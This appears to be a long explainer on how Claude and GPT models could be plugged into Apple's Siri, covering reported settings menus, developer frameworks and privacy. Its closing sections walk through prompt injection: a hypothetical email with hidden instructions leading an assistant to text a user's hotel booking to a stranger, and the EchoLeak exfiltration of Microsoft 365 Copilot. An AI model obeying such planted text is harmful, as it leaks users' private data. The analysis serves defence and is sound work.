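| | Model Delegation | Inference Providing |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the system | App Intents | Model Manager Services |
| Outside model in pdfu's demonstration | Claude | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| What it replaces | Nothing. Claude joins ChatGPT in the "Ask…" menu | Apple's server model |
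| How the user reaches it | Picks or names the chatbot | Talks to Siri as usual |
| Who plans the steps | The chatbot interprets the request and can hand it back to Siri | The outside model, using Apple's planner prompt and tools |
| Who carries out system actions | Siri | Apple's system, in response to the model's tool calls |
| Tasks shown | A reminder and a CSV file | Searching and summarising mail, messaging a contact |

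## The reported Extensions menu and why it has not appeared

Neither of pdfu's demonstrations shows how an ordinary user would choose an outside model. Apple has reportedly built a settings menu called Extensions for this. Almost everything known about the menu comes from Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist who covers Apple, and there is no public demonstration of it.

### What Gurman reported

Gurman first reported on 26 March that Apple would let other chatbots work with Siri as ChatGPT already did. His story, Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026), cited unnamed people with knowledge of the plans. AppleWorld.Today's *Gurman doubles down on statement that Apple plans to add an Extensions* (2026) reports that he also quoted small print that day from the Settings app in an internal version of iOS 27, according to which Extensions "allow agents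 from installed apps to work with Siri". The menu would also direct users to a new App Store section for more AI services. In a newsletter three days later, he called this section "a marketplace of sorts for third-party AI integrations", according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Rumored to Feature All-New Siri App With 'Extensions' Feature* (2026).

Put together, the reports describe this sequence:

1. An AI company adds support for Extensions to its App Store app.
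2. The user installs the app, either from the new App Store section or through a download link in Settings.
3. The user enables the company's service in the Apple Intelligence and Siri part of Settings.
4. The user chooses the service in Siri's "Search or Ask" view, or for another feature that supports Extensions.

The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* claims that Apple's users would get Claude and Gemini without a separate download, which contradicts the small print's reference to installed apps. The apps also matter to Apple's income. MacRumors, citing Bloomberg, reports that Apple could earn more from AI subscriptions bought through the App Store.

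In May, Gurman reported that the plan also covered writing and images, and that Apple was testing the system internally with Google and Anthropic. Reuters relayed the Bloomberg story and got no immediate reply from Apple. iClarified's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across Apple Intelligence* (2026) adds, from the same story, that users could assign different voices to different services, so they could hear whether Siri or Claude was answering, and that Apple would include a notice that it was not responsible for outside models' output.

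### Changing the provider for writing and images

Writing Tools can correct selected text, rewrite it in another tone or summarise it. Image Playground makes pictures from a description. ChatGPT is so far the only alternative to Apple's models in both.

A user who chose another provider would probably see the same buttons, but that company's service would produce the result. If the user had chosen Claude and asked for a friendlier version of an email, the text would go to Claude and the new version would come back into the email, without the email app needing its own link to Claude. The user could also choose one company for text and another for images, which would be useful because a service that writes well may not make images.

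The reports conflict on how permanent the choice would be. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) describes outside services as a possible "default" for Writing Tools and Image Playground, but the message it quotes from Apple's test software offers access to installed apps' AI abilities "on demand". If Claude were the default, every small correction might go to Anthropic. With on-demand access, Apple's models would presumably keep the routine work and the user would call on Claude for particular jobs, much as with ChatGPT now. The message is the better evidence because it is in Apple's own words, though Apple may have changed it since.

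### Who has seen the menu

Apple said nothing about Extensions at its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), which opened on 8 June. Two days later Pritchard (2026), in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*, singled it out as the important feature still missing from iOS 27. Gurman wrote about it again on 14 June. MacRumors' *These Three Unannounced iOS 27 and watchOS 27 Features Are Still Coming* (2026) relays his report that Apple employees had been using the feature for months on internal versions of the system. The first developer beta already contained support for it, including a settings panel and an App Store section that Apple had built but not switched on.

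Apple had also discussed the system with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including an entitlement they would have to apply for. These discussions do not mean that any of the three had agreed to take part.

Accounts of the June newsletter differ on where the menu for switching between Siri and ChatGPT appeared. iClarified's *Apple Has Built a Framework for Third-Party AI Models in Siri* (2026) places it in Apple's internal builds, while MacRumors writes that anyone with the first betas could see it. MacRumors is right, since Mendes found the menu in the June beta. But this menu only lets a user pick a chatbot for a conversation. The user would first have to enable Claude or Gemini in a separate settings panel.

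| Part | Where people have seen it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Switch between Siri and ChatGPT | Public versions of iOS 27 and macOS Golden Gate | Anyone with Siri AI can check it |
| Claude in that switch | pdfu's Mac | A video |
| Settings panel for providers | Apple's internal versions | Gurman's account and two quoted messages |
| App Store section | Apple's internal versions | Gurman's account |
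| Claude or Gemini in Writing Tools and Image Playground | Apple's internal tests | Gurman's unnamed sources |

The Extensions menu and Model Delegation probably belong to the same feature. pdfu described Claude as "a Siri Extension", which matches the menu's name, and Model Delegation needs an entitlement that Apple has not opened to outside developers, which matches the talks Gurman reported. Separate voices also make sense only if the user knows that another chatbot is answering. However, the quoted parts of pdfu's posts do not mention a settings menu or a choice of provider for writing and images, so they do not support TechSpot's account, which treats the menu and the two interfaces as one feature.

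Inference Providing matches the reported menu less closely. It replaces the model behind Siri while Siri still answers in its own voice, and nothing Gurman reported in the spring clearly describes this. Readers who expect the menu to let Claude do Siri's planning may therefore be disappointed. The link to Writing Tools and Image Playground is also unknown, because pdfu demonstrated neither.

### How far to trust the reports

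MacRumors, iClarified, 9to5Mac and Reuters were all relaying one reporter's account of Extensions, which relied on anonymous sources, so the evidence is narrower than the number of articles makes it look. After the keynote did not include the feature, the Apple commentator John Gruber mocked the March story in Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2026), suggesting that perhaps Apple had run out of time or forgotten to announce it.

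Gruber had a point about the announcement, because MacRumors had written in March that Apple planned to present the feature at that keynote. But Gurman's account has held up better on whether Apple had built it. pdfu's demonstrations, which came from inspecting the software rather than from Gurman's sources, showed that Apple had built a way for Claude to work in Siri.

Gurman's June newsletter named three features that Apple had finished but held back, and only Extensions is still missing. The other two offer a way to check the newsletter's reliability. MacRumors' *iOS 27 RC Adds Long-Rumored Camera App Controls Customization* (2026) reports that the first, a Camera app with controls that users can rearrange, arrived in the near-final version of iOS 27 in September. Gurman had the timing right but expected Apple to save it for the iPhone 18 Pro, and Apple gave it to every iPhone that can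 run iOS 27. 9to5Mac's *watchOS 27 will add new Siri Modular face for Apple Watch* describes what is probably the second, a new Modular watch face, which Apple announced with its new watches that month.

### Explanations for Apple's silence

Apple has not explained why it left Extensions out of the conference. Gurman offered four reasons, which MacRumors labels "theories", and The Next Web condensed them into three "strategic pressures". The facts behind these reasons are mostly well supported, but their connection to Apple's decision is inferred in every case.

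One theory is that Apple held the menu back because of a dispute with the European Union over how much access rival assistants must get. During the conference week, Apple confirmed that it would withhold Siri AI there because of the dispute. It was telling regulators that such access endangered users' data, and regulators could easily have cited a demonstration of Claude inside Siri in reply. Offering Claude this way would not quite contradict Apple's warning, since Siri kept control of the Reminders app in pdfu's demonstration and Apple could argue that this is the safe way to admit a rival, but the distinction would be awkward to explain on stage.

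Two of Gurman's theories concern presentation: Apple wanted attention for its own rebuilt assistant, and it already had to explain why Google's technology was involved. The Next Web adds some evidence that Siri AI was still fragile. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, called its ability to act for the user "experimental". In Gurman's test, the beta was slow, sometimes cancelled or misunderstood requests, and was roughly level with the leading chatbots of six months earlier. A menu of stronger competitors would have made it look worse by comparison. This explains the silence in June well, but it explains the autumn less well, because the menu stayed switched off even after Siri AI shipped in September.

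The remaining theory is that Apple feared a lawsuit from OpenAI if it publicly ended ChatGPT's position as the only outside chatbot in Siri. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI's lawyers were working with an outside firm on possible action, including a notice of breach of contract. OpenAI had expected the 2024 partnership to bring in billions of dollars in subscriptions. It complained that users had to ask for ChatGPT by name and that the answers appeared in cramped windows.

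Those complaints are about how Apple presented ChatGPT, and adding Claude would not obviously make them worse. Several reports call ChatGPT's place in Siri "exclusive", but that seems to have been true only in practice. In November 2025 Apple and OpenAI both argued in court that no exclusivity deal prevented Apple from adding other chatbots, according to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025). They were defending themselves against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which wanted its Grok chatbot in Siri and said Apple had turned it down. OpenAI would find it hard to sue over a lost exclusive right after telling a court that it had none. It might still sue over another part of the contract, and Apple could reasonably have wanted to avoid giving it a new grievance.

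### Apple and OpenAI since June

Apple sued first, accusing OpenAI on 10 July of stealing trade secrets to build hardware for ChatGPT. ABC News' *Apple files lawsuit accusing ChatGPT maker OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2026) called the suit "a major rupture" in the companies' partnership. CBS News' *Apple sues OpenAI, accusing ChatGPT maker of stealing trade secrets* reports that the suit also alleges theft by two OpenAI employees and a "pattern of misconduct".

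AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026), published on 24 September, traces OpenAI's complaint about Siri to a filing in the xAI case. In October OpenAI answered Apple's suit with a similar accusation. It alleged that a former employee had given Apple confidential files about an unreleased AI product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. OpenAI asked the judge for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims.

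None of these claims is about the Extensions menu, and the trade secrets case concerns devices rather than Siri. The dispute weakens the theory that Apple is keeping the menu hidden to stay on good terms with OpenAI, since Apple itself went to court. It may also give Apple a stronger commercial reason to offer Claude and Gemini. However, ChatGPT is still available in Siri, and lawyers on both sides may prefer to leave that integration unchanged while OpenAI could still bring a claim over the contract.

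### Hidden code as a guide to what ships

pdfu has been right before. On 7 September, MacRumors' *Five iPhone 18 Pro Camera Features Seemingly Leak in Code* (2026) covered a find in iOS 27 that included code for correcting lens distortion according to the aperture, the opening that lets light into a camera. The system could blend up to four reference points to smooth the result, which would be useful mainly for a camera whose aperture changes. Two days later Apple (2026) announced the iPhone 18 Pro with a variable aperture.

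That case was easy because observers already expected the new camera, the phones existed, and the launch was days away. A software-only feature has no such deadline, and Apple can leave its code switched off for as long as it likes.

Google's place in Siri is a less encouraging precedent. Apple said in 2024 that it wanted to offer more chatbots in Siri, such as Gemini, and this seemed to be confirmed when the code sleuth found "Google" beside "OpenAI" in Apple Intelligence. But as 9to5Mac wrote before this year's conference, "that never happened". People who read the code as a sign of cooperation with Google were right, but Apple used Google's technology to build its own models instead of adding Gemini to Siri's menu.

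The same could happen to parts of this discovery. Inference Providing might only let Apple change suppliers, without giving users a choice. The evidence for the Extensions menu is stronger than it was for Gemini, because it includes working interfaces, text written for users and reported talks about permissions. Gurman has "no doubt" that the menu will arrive eventually. Some version probably will, but the evidence gives no date and does not settle which companies or features it would include.

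### Signs of the menu since September

In late July, 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 will bring five new features not yet announced, per rumors* (2026) reported that ChatGPT was still the only alternative to Siri in the beta, and that neither Claude nor Gemini was available for text or images. 9to5Mac expected all the missing options to arrive together, perhaps in an update such as iOS 27.1.

Apple has since improved Siri AI in other ways. iOS 27.2, released on 26 October, lets it recall earlier conversations, and the iOS 27.3 beta in November added the access for app actions that Levytam described. More abilities are due next spring, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026). As of early December, there are no reports of the Extensions menu in any of these versions, and no source connects it with the spring releases.

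The menu's absence from the updates is weaker evidence against its release than it would be for most features. Gurman said its switch is on Apple's servers, so Apple might be able to turn it on without a new version of iOS. But Apple would still have to grant the entitlement to outside companies, which would have to add extensions to their apps. An Apple guide to Model Delegation, an application form for the entitlement, or a Siri extension in a Claude app update would therefore be a better early sign of a release than more hidden code.

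## What Apple already lets developers do with outside models and Siri

Apple has kept the Extensions menu and Model Delegation closed, but developers can already use two public tools. The Foundation Models framework lets them use Claude or Gemini in their apps, and App Intents lets Siri use their apps' content and actions. In both cases, Siri itself still runs on Apple's models.

### Choosing the model inside an app

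The Foundation Models framework began in 2025 as a way for apps to use Apple's small on-device model. On 8 June, Apple (2026) announced that developers could now use it with "models of their choice, like Claude and Gemini", or with any other provider that supports a new protocol. For example, a recipe app could use Apple's model to shorten instructions and Claude to plan a week's meals. The developer Magda describes the change in *Foundation Models, Year Two* as replacing a single model with a "model slot".

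The code an app needs is short. This example adapts a sample from Apple's *Bring an LLM provider to the Foundation Models framework* (2026), the conference session in which Webb presented the protocol:

```swift
import FoundationModels

let small = SystemLanguageModel()                // on the device
let large = PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel()   // on Apple's servers

let session = LanguageModelSession(model: small)
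let reply = try await session.respond(to: "Shorten this recipe.")
```

The session holds the conversation. To use the larger model, the developer writes `large` instead of `small` when creating the session and changes nothing else. Claude or Gemini would go in the same place, once the developer has added a code package from the model's provider. In June, Webb said that Anthropic and Google would release such packages "soon". A feature called Dynamic Profiles lets an app change models partway through a conversation.

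The choice of model also determines where the user's text goes and who bears the cost:

| Model | Where it runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | The user's device | Free for the developer |
| Apple's server model | Private Cloud Compute | Free for members of the App Store Small Business Program whose apps have fewer than 2 million first-time downloads |
| The developer's own model, through Apple's Core AI framework | The user's device | No charge per request |
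| Claude or Gemini | The cloud | Not given in Apple's announcement or guide |

Apple's session hints at how developers might pay for Claude or Gemini. Webb advised providers against having developers paste in an API key, the secret code that identifies a paying account, presumably because anyone who extracted it from the app could run up charges. Apple recommends a sign-in flow or a way to supply access credentials instead. One of its sample error messages is for a user who has reached a subscription's monthly limit. A developer could therefore pay for all the requests and recover the cost through the app's price, or let users sign in with their own subscriptions, if the provider allows it.

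### How the protocol works

A provider has to write two pieces of code. LanguageModel holds the model's settings and lists what it can do, such as calling tools or producing data in a fixed structure. LanguageModelExecutor handles the requests.

For each request, the executor receives the whole conversation as a list of entries, which can be the developer's instructions, the user's prompts, the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the results of those calls, or its answers. The executor converts them to the format the provider's model requires, sends them, and passes the reply back piece by piece, so the user can start reading before the model has finished. It can also report the prompt's length before the answer begins, so the developer can track costs.

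Models accept different options, so some requests have no exact translation. If a developer wants the model always to pick its most likely next word, but the provider's service only has a "temperature" setting, which controls randomness, the executor can set the temperature to zero and get much the same result. But if the developer asks for a form with many required fields and allows only a few words of output, the executor can't approximate the request faithfully, and Webb advises returning an error.

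pdfu's extension for GPT-5.6 presumably did similar translation work for Siri. The important difference is in the tools. In the public framework, the app's developer defines the tools that the model can call on the device, and the provider can add others that run on its own servers, such as web search. Claude in a recipe app could search the recipes if the developer had written a tool for that, but it would not receive Siri's tools for reading mail or sending messages.

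Developers have asked Apple whether the protocol could also let Siri use outside models. In *Foundation Models framework*, a thread on Apple's forum, one asked whether a provider supplied by an app would become "selectable by Siri AI for system actions". Apple's engineer replied with a link to Webb's session, which covers models inside apps and doesn't mention Siri. In another thread, *On Siri & Apple Intelligence*, a developer asked whether an outside model could ever handle requests made through the system-wide Siri interface. The only reply was a question about what the developer meant by Siri's "weight list", a term the developer had used in the same question. Apple has not ruled the idea out in these replies, but its published examples all put the outside model inside an app.

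### What Siri can use in an app

App Intents works in the other direction, with the app offering actions and Siri deciding when to use them. An intent is a single action and the code that performs it. In the example from Apple's *App Intents* documentation, a music app defines songs and albums as entities and playing them as an intent. When the developer builds the app, Apple's tools generate a description of these definitions for Siri and other parts of the system.

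App Schemas are Apple's templates for common actions and content, grouped into subject areas called domains. If an app's action follows a schema, Siri can recognize the type of action without the developer listing phrases that users might say. Schemas for content add an app's items to Spotlight's semantic index, which supports searches by meaning as well as by exact words. Apple says Siri can then show an item and credit the app it came from.

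The templates were also the main limit on Siri AI at launch. Viticci (2026) recalls in *Siri AI’s Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious* that Siri AI supported only a small set of domains that Apple had prepared for the first version. Developers had noticed this in June. In the forum thread *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a developer who had watched Apple's sessions concluded that apps had to fit the published schemas to work with the new Siri.

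In July, Lovejoy (2026) reported in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* that Siri AI could read the remaining charge from electric-car apps in the third beta, although a colleague at 9to5Mac tried it without success. By September, Siri AI worked with more apps, but still only for specific tasks. Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)*, quotes Apple's launch announcement, which said Siri could already send texts in WhatsApp and play a book on Audible. Drafting an email in Outlook and searching Notability, a note-taking app, were to follow "soon".

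### Reaching a chatbot through an app action

An AI company could use App Intents to make its chatbot available in Siri. Suppose the Claude app offered an action called "Ask Claude" that takes one piece of text. A user might say, "Ask Claude which of these phone contracts costs less over two years." Siri's model would choose the action and fill in the text, the app would send it to Anthropic, and Siri would present the answer.

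Apple lets an action ask the user a question while it runs, so Claude's app could ask how many gigabytes the user needs. According to Apple's *App Intents updates*, an action can also keep working in the background for longer and report its progress, and the developer can handle cancellation and undo. This partly answers the forum question about actions that take minutes to finish, but it doesn't explain where Siri would show a result that arrives late.

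The user might notice little difference from Model Delegation with a simple question. The differences would show in longer or less predictable work:

- Siri's model decides what to put in the text. If it shortens the question or leaves out one of the contracts, Claude never sees the missing part.
- A follow-up such as "And over three years?" goes to Siri first, which has to recognise that it belongs to Claude and call the action again.
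- Claude's answer comes back as the result of an action. Siri could go on to create a reminder from it, but Siri's model would have to choose that step.
- Offering an action does not put Claude in the "Ask…" menu beside ChatGPT.

For these reasons an app action suits a single, well-defined question better than a conversation.

The same *App Intents* documentation mentions a way to open a conversational app from the iPhone's side button. This makes a chatbot quicker to open, which matters for voice use, but the overview describes only opening the app. Apple also cautions that some features depend on the region and local law.

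### The iOS 27.3 developer preview

On 3 November Apple stopped limiting developers to its own templates, at least for testing. *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the announcement of the Siri AI Developer Preview, which lets "any developer" connect an app to Siri AI in the 27.3 betas for iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro. Siri can now use custom actions that fit no schema, such as checking a delivery or booking a table, and find any content an app has added to the semantic index.

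Users also have to name the app less often. Tsai quotes an example from Benjamin Mayo of 9to5Mac: if a ride-sharing app is showing a trip in progress, Siri will apply "change the ride address" to that app.

Developers welcomed the change. Jordan Morgan, whom Tsai also quotes, had complained about having to squeeze apps "into boxes Apple picked". Another developer, Greg Pierce, hadn't expected the change before Apple's next annual conference. Anders Borum was pleased too, but wanted a way to offer an action to Siri alone, because an action that works well for Siri isn't always right for Shortcuts, Apple's automation app.

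The other addition is skills, which are written instructions for requests that need several actions. A skill can explain which action to use for each step, in what order, how to choose between similar items, and what to avoid. Developers write skills in Markdown, a simple format for text with headings and lists. A skill for the time-tracking app whose developer couldn't get Siri to rename a timer might look like this invented example:

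```markdown
# Rename a running timer

1. Use "Find Timer" to get the timer that is running.
2. If several are running, ask the user which one.
3. Use "Rename Timer" with the new name.

Do not stop or restart the timer.
```

Viticci found in the beta's code that Siri's planner first gets only a list of skill names and short descriptions. If a skill seems to fit the request, the planner calls a tool named view_skill to load the skill's full text and follows it for that turn. The model in the June prompt loaded tool definitions the same way.

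The timer skill could help if Siri's model failed to plan the second step, but not if Apple's system ends the request after the first step.

Apple's own apps also use the new abilities. The first beta contains three skills from Apple, including one for selecting and editing text in Notes. Viticci noticed that in its skills for managing files, Apple explains Siri's tools by comparing them with bash commands, typed instructions for controlling a computer. Language models are trained on many bash commands, so the comparison probably helps a model use an unfamiliar tool correctly.

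That approach could also help an outside model, if Apple ever opened Inference Providing. Apple's skills follow an open format called Agent Skills. In a post that Tsai reproduces, the developer Steve Troughton-Smith says he expects agents such as Claude or Codex to be able to use the same files. A model that replaced Apple's server model would still have to work with Siri's private tools, but it could read each app's instructions in a format that other AI agents already use.

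### What the preview changes for AI companies

The preview lets Siri work with more apps, but Apple's planner remains in control. The headline on Hardy's report, "Siri AI opens to third-party apps", is accurate, though readers could easily take it to mean that Siri now accepts other models.

Even so, Anthropic could now define "Ask Claude" as a custom action without finding a schema for it, and add a skill explaining when to use it, perhaps for turning notes into tables. App Intents lets an action return a file, so a version of pdfu's CSV example might be possible with public tools alone. Someone would have to build it to find out whether the Siri app shows the file in the conversation and whether Siri follows a skill that sends work to a competing assistant.

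According to Levytam, developers can only test their integrations internally until App Store submissions open in spring 2027. EconoTimes expects the integrations to reach customers within a few months (*Apple Opens Siri AI Preview for App Actions Across Four Systems*, 2026). App Store review will be the first real test of how Apple treats an AI company that uses skills to promote its own chatbot inside Siri.

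### The position in December 2026

ChatGPT is the only outside chatbot confirmed in the "Ask…" menu of the released systems, based on Nicolas's check in September. The passages Tsai quotes from Apple's November announcement are about apps rather than chatbots, so they don't show whether the menu has changed since.

Neither Model Delegation nor Inference Providing has a confirmed public release. The closest public equivalent to Inference Providing is the LanguageModel protocol, which also lets another company's model replace Apple's, but only within the app that uses it. The closest equivalent to Model Delegation is a custom action with a skill, which can bring a chatbot's answer into Siri, but Siri's model still controls the conversation.

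## Personal data and security when an outside model works inside Siri

When an app uses Claude through Apple's public framework, the app's developer decides what Claude can read. Siri can access much more of the device. In *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, Klosowski (2026) warned readers of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that Siri AI's greater usefulness comes "at the cost of deeper access". That warning was about Siri running on Apple's own models. An outside model would involve a second company, and the two routes that pdfu found would give that company very different amounts of data.

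### What the provider receives

With Model Delegation, the provider gets the user's request and any data Siri adds to it. The accounts of the Claude demonstration don't list that data, but the ChatGPT link is a reasonable guide. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, OpenAI receives the request, any attached documents or photos, and the user's time zone, country, language, feature in use and device type. Apple hides the user's IP address but passes on an approximate location.

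Claude needed little more than the request to handle the reminder. A user who attached a contract or a medical letter would send Claude far more personal data, but would at least have chosen the document.

With Inference Providing, the outside model chooses which searches to request, and Nicolas notes that the results it receives can include personal data. *苹果Siri AI可替换为Anthropic Claude或OpenAI ChatGPT* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that in pdfu's second demonstration, the results included emails on a particular topic, and GPT-5.6 summarised them and the tasks they contained. In the invented request about Maria's dinner, OpenAI would receive Maria's email and phone number, although Maria had never agreed to that.

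Apple (2026) says that the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox "work entirely on device". A replacement model would receive only the results of its searches, so its provider would not get a copy of everything on the phone. But those searches can cover messages, emails, photos and content that any app adds to Spotlight. Over months of ordinary requests, the results could give the provider a detailed picture of the user's life.

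### How Private Cloud Compute protects a request

A large model can't work on encrypted text, so the server that runs it has to decrypt the request first. Encryption on the way there doesn't control what the server's owner does next. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's original technical description, explains how Apple tries to close that gap:

1. The device gets a small selection of available servers. It checks their certificates and confirms that their software matches a version in a public log.
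2. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. The machines that distribute the traffic have no key.
3. The request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's IP address. A single-use credential proves that the request is valid without identifying the user.
4. The server runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

Several design choices reinforce the deletion. The servers run only code that Apple has signed, and they can't load more while running. Apple left out the remote login tools that administrators normally use, along with general-purpose logging, so only a fixed set of measurements can leave the machine. Each restart creates new storage keys, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable. An attacker who took over one server could read a small share of the requests but could not direct a particular person's requests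 to it.

Outside researchers can check much of this. Apple promised to publish the software for every production version within 90 days of its entry in the log, and nobody can remove an entry without detection. Researchers can also run a slightly modified copy on a Mac, and Apple pays for important findings. Florian Schaub, who studies privacy at the University of Michigan, points out in Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* that consumers often can't inspect code themselves, but they benefit if researchers and regulators do.

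The tier in Google Cloud runs AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the model whose work GPT-5.6 most plausibly took over. Its security is harder to judge. Apple can't rely on its own chips there, so it keeps a tamper-evident record of all the hardware. It also requires security systems from at least two independent vendors to verify the software on components that could leak user data. Scientific American wrote in June that the security of this arrangement would rest largely on Apple's word until the company opened it to inspection. InfoQ reported in July that Apple planned to publish an updated security guide later in the year.

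Even when Siri uses Apple's own models, Apple's promise not to keep data covers Private Cloud Compute rather than everything connected with Siri. The Siri app can keep conversations forever, and it syncs them through iCloud. Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything* explains how to limit storage to 30 days or a year. Before Siri AI, Apple could also keep transcripts of requests for up to two years under a random identifier, according to its *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* (February 2026). AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) reports that, starting with iOS 27, Apple asks users to opt in to training on their data.

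### Which guarantees end at another company's servers

If an extension sends a request straight to OpenAI or Anthropic, none of Apple's five requirements applies automatically.

| Requirement | In Private Cloud Compute | On the provider's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| No retention | The server deletes the data after answering | Depends on the provider's terms and the account's settings |
| Technical enforcement | The device refuses servers it cannot verify | Apple can set conditions by contract |
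| No special access for staff | Apple left out the tools that would allow it | Depends on the provider's internal controls |
| No targeting of one user | The relay and the credential hide who is asking | A signed-in account identifies the user, even if Apple hides the IP address |
| Software open to inspection | Apple publishes it | Not part of the published terms for ChatGPT |

For example, 凤凰网 also mentions a log of GPT-5.6's answers on OpenAI's web platform. A summary of someone's emails repeats some of their content, so that content remained in the log after the request. A consumer product could have different settings from a developer account. Apple built Private Cloud Compute so that no such log could exist.

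The privacy guarantees of Private Cloud Compute come from the servers, not the model, so Claude could have the same protection if Apple ran it there. That was the plan in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI trained versions of their models for Apple's servers. Apple's arrangement with Google is similar, and 9to5Mac reported before the launch that the contract also barred Google from training on Apple customers' requests. When an extension connects to a provider's own data centre, the user's data is protected only by the contract, if there is one.

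### The terms for ChatGPT, and the gap for Claude

The ChatGPT link shows what Apple can get from an outside company by agreement. The terms depend on whether the user signs in.

| | Without a ChatGPT account | Signed in to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | OpenAI must not keep the request or the answer, unless the law requires it | OpenAI may log requests, attachments and session history |
| Training | OpenAI must not train on the data | OpenAI may train on it, depending on the user's settings |
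| Rules that apply | Apple's conditions for the link | OpenAI's privacy policy and the user's account settings |

These terms come from Apple's text of December 2025, before iOS 27. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations* agrees with Apple's text on the main points, though it still refers to iOS 18. Signed-in users can keep their conversations out of training by switching off "Improve the model for everyone". Business accounts stay under OpenAI's commitments to business customers. If someone starts without an account and then continues the conversation in the ChatGPT app, OpenAI's ordinary privacy policy applies.

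Signing in weakens the privacy terms but brings paid features. OpenAI says that a linked account also saves Siri conversations to the user's history, but Biswas found them missing in the iOS 27 beta. OpenAI may still have kept them, because a company can log a request without showing it to the user.

Apple can also store the recording and transcript of a request, even if ChatGPT answers it, when the "Improve Siri and Dictation" setting is on, according to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*. Apple collects only limited details about the answer, such as its approximate size.

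Apple's terms apply only to OpenAI. For Claude, Apple could negotiate the same ban on storage and training, or it could handle each request under the user's own Claude account and settings. The second option would be simpler for Anthropic and would let users keep their conversations, but they would lose the protection that people without a ChatGPT account have now. The ChatGPT terms suit a chatbot that receives one question at a time, but a model that replaces Siri's planner would need stricter terms because it would receive other people's emails and messages without the user selecting them.

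### How an email can give the assistant orders

Attackers can steal personal data through prompt injection even if the provider deletes everything. In this attack, text that the model reads contains instructions, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The attacker can put these instructions in an email, a web page or a shared document, without breaking into the phone or the server.

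Suppose a user asks Siri to summarise the day's emails and text the main points to a colleague. One email, from a stranger, contains instructions near the end for AI assistants to find the user's latest hotel booking and text it to a certain number.

The device finds the emails and sends their contents to the model, which then has the user's request and the stranger's passage in the same stream of text. A model that resists the attack treats the passage as part of the email and may warn the user. Otherwise, it searches for the booking and then calls the messaging tool with the stranger's number. Both tool calls are correctly formatted, so the device can't detect from their format that the user never wanted them.

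Willison calls the combination that makes this theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The theft fails if any one of these is missing. If an assistant could read the emails but not send anything, it might still write a misleading summary, but the booking would stay on the phone. Scientific American points out that a phone assistant with Siri AI's abilities has all three elements of the trifecta.

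Researchers have shown that such an attack can work on a finished product. In 2025 the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, and named it EchoLeak. The researchers placed instructions in a single email, and Copilot followed them when the recipient later asked about something unrelated. The attack sent data out through an image that loaded automatically, so the victim didn't have to click anything and saw nothing unusual. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and no one is known to have exploited it before then.

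EchoLeak shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed, and Siri's tools differ from Copilot's. When Scientific American published its article in June, no independent researchers had tested the new Siri in real-world use. A useful test would mix many different hostile emails with ordinary ones and count how often the assistant tried to send private data, how often the system stopped it, and how often a user approved the message anyway.

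Inference Providing exposes the outside model directly to this attack, because the model reads the results of its own searches and decides what to do next. Claude was safer in the reminder example because it had no stranger's text to read. But when the user attaches a document or Claude looks something up on the web, instructions hidden in that text could influence what Claude passes back to Siri. If Claude passes back an ordinary sentence and Siri treats it like a request from the user, Siri might act on an attacker's instructions. A tool call with a few fixed fields would leave less room for this, although it could still contain a false date or a wrong name.

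### What stands between the model and the action

On both routes, Apple's system carries out the action, which stops a model from inventing abilities but not from misusing the ones it has. With Model Delegation, Siri may be able to reject something odd before acting. With Inference Providing, no second model is known to review the outside model's decisions.

User confirmation is the strongest protection against the theft in the example, provided that the system requires it. A hijacked model can ignore a rule in its prompt, but it can't approve a dialog box that the device shows to the user. The box also has to show the recipient and the full text, not just "Send message?", so that the user has a fair chance of noticing that the hotel booking is going to an unknown number. People also approve requests out of habit when an assistant asks too often. 凤凰网 does not mention a confirmation before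 GPT-5.6 sent its message.

EchoLeak shows another weakness, because it involved no message that a user could have refused to send. For Siri, Apple would have to check every way data can leave, including links, images and web searches, as well as obvious actions such as sending an email.

Limits on tools reduce the damage in a similar way. A model that can search only three times has less opportunity to collect private data, and a model that gets only an email's sender and subject can't leak the rest. But the software has to enforce these limits. If the three-search rule exists only in the planner prompt, a model that is already following someone else's instructions may ignore it. A stricter rule would stop the assistant from contacting a new number after reading a stranger's email in the same request. That would block the theft, but also some reasonable requests, such as texting a plumber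 whose number is in an email.

Users also need to know which company is answering. Model Delegation makes this fairly clear because they pick Claude or say its name. With Inference Providing, they hear Siri's usual voice and may forget that they changed the model. Apple already has a notice that could help. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* describes a prompt in iOS 26 and iOS 27 for permission before certain drawing features send data to Google Cloud. A prompt for every step of Siri's planning would be too disruptive, so Apple would more likely ask once, when the user switches on the provider. A small label on each answer could then remind them.

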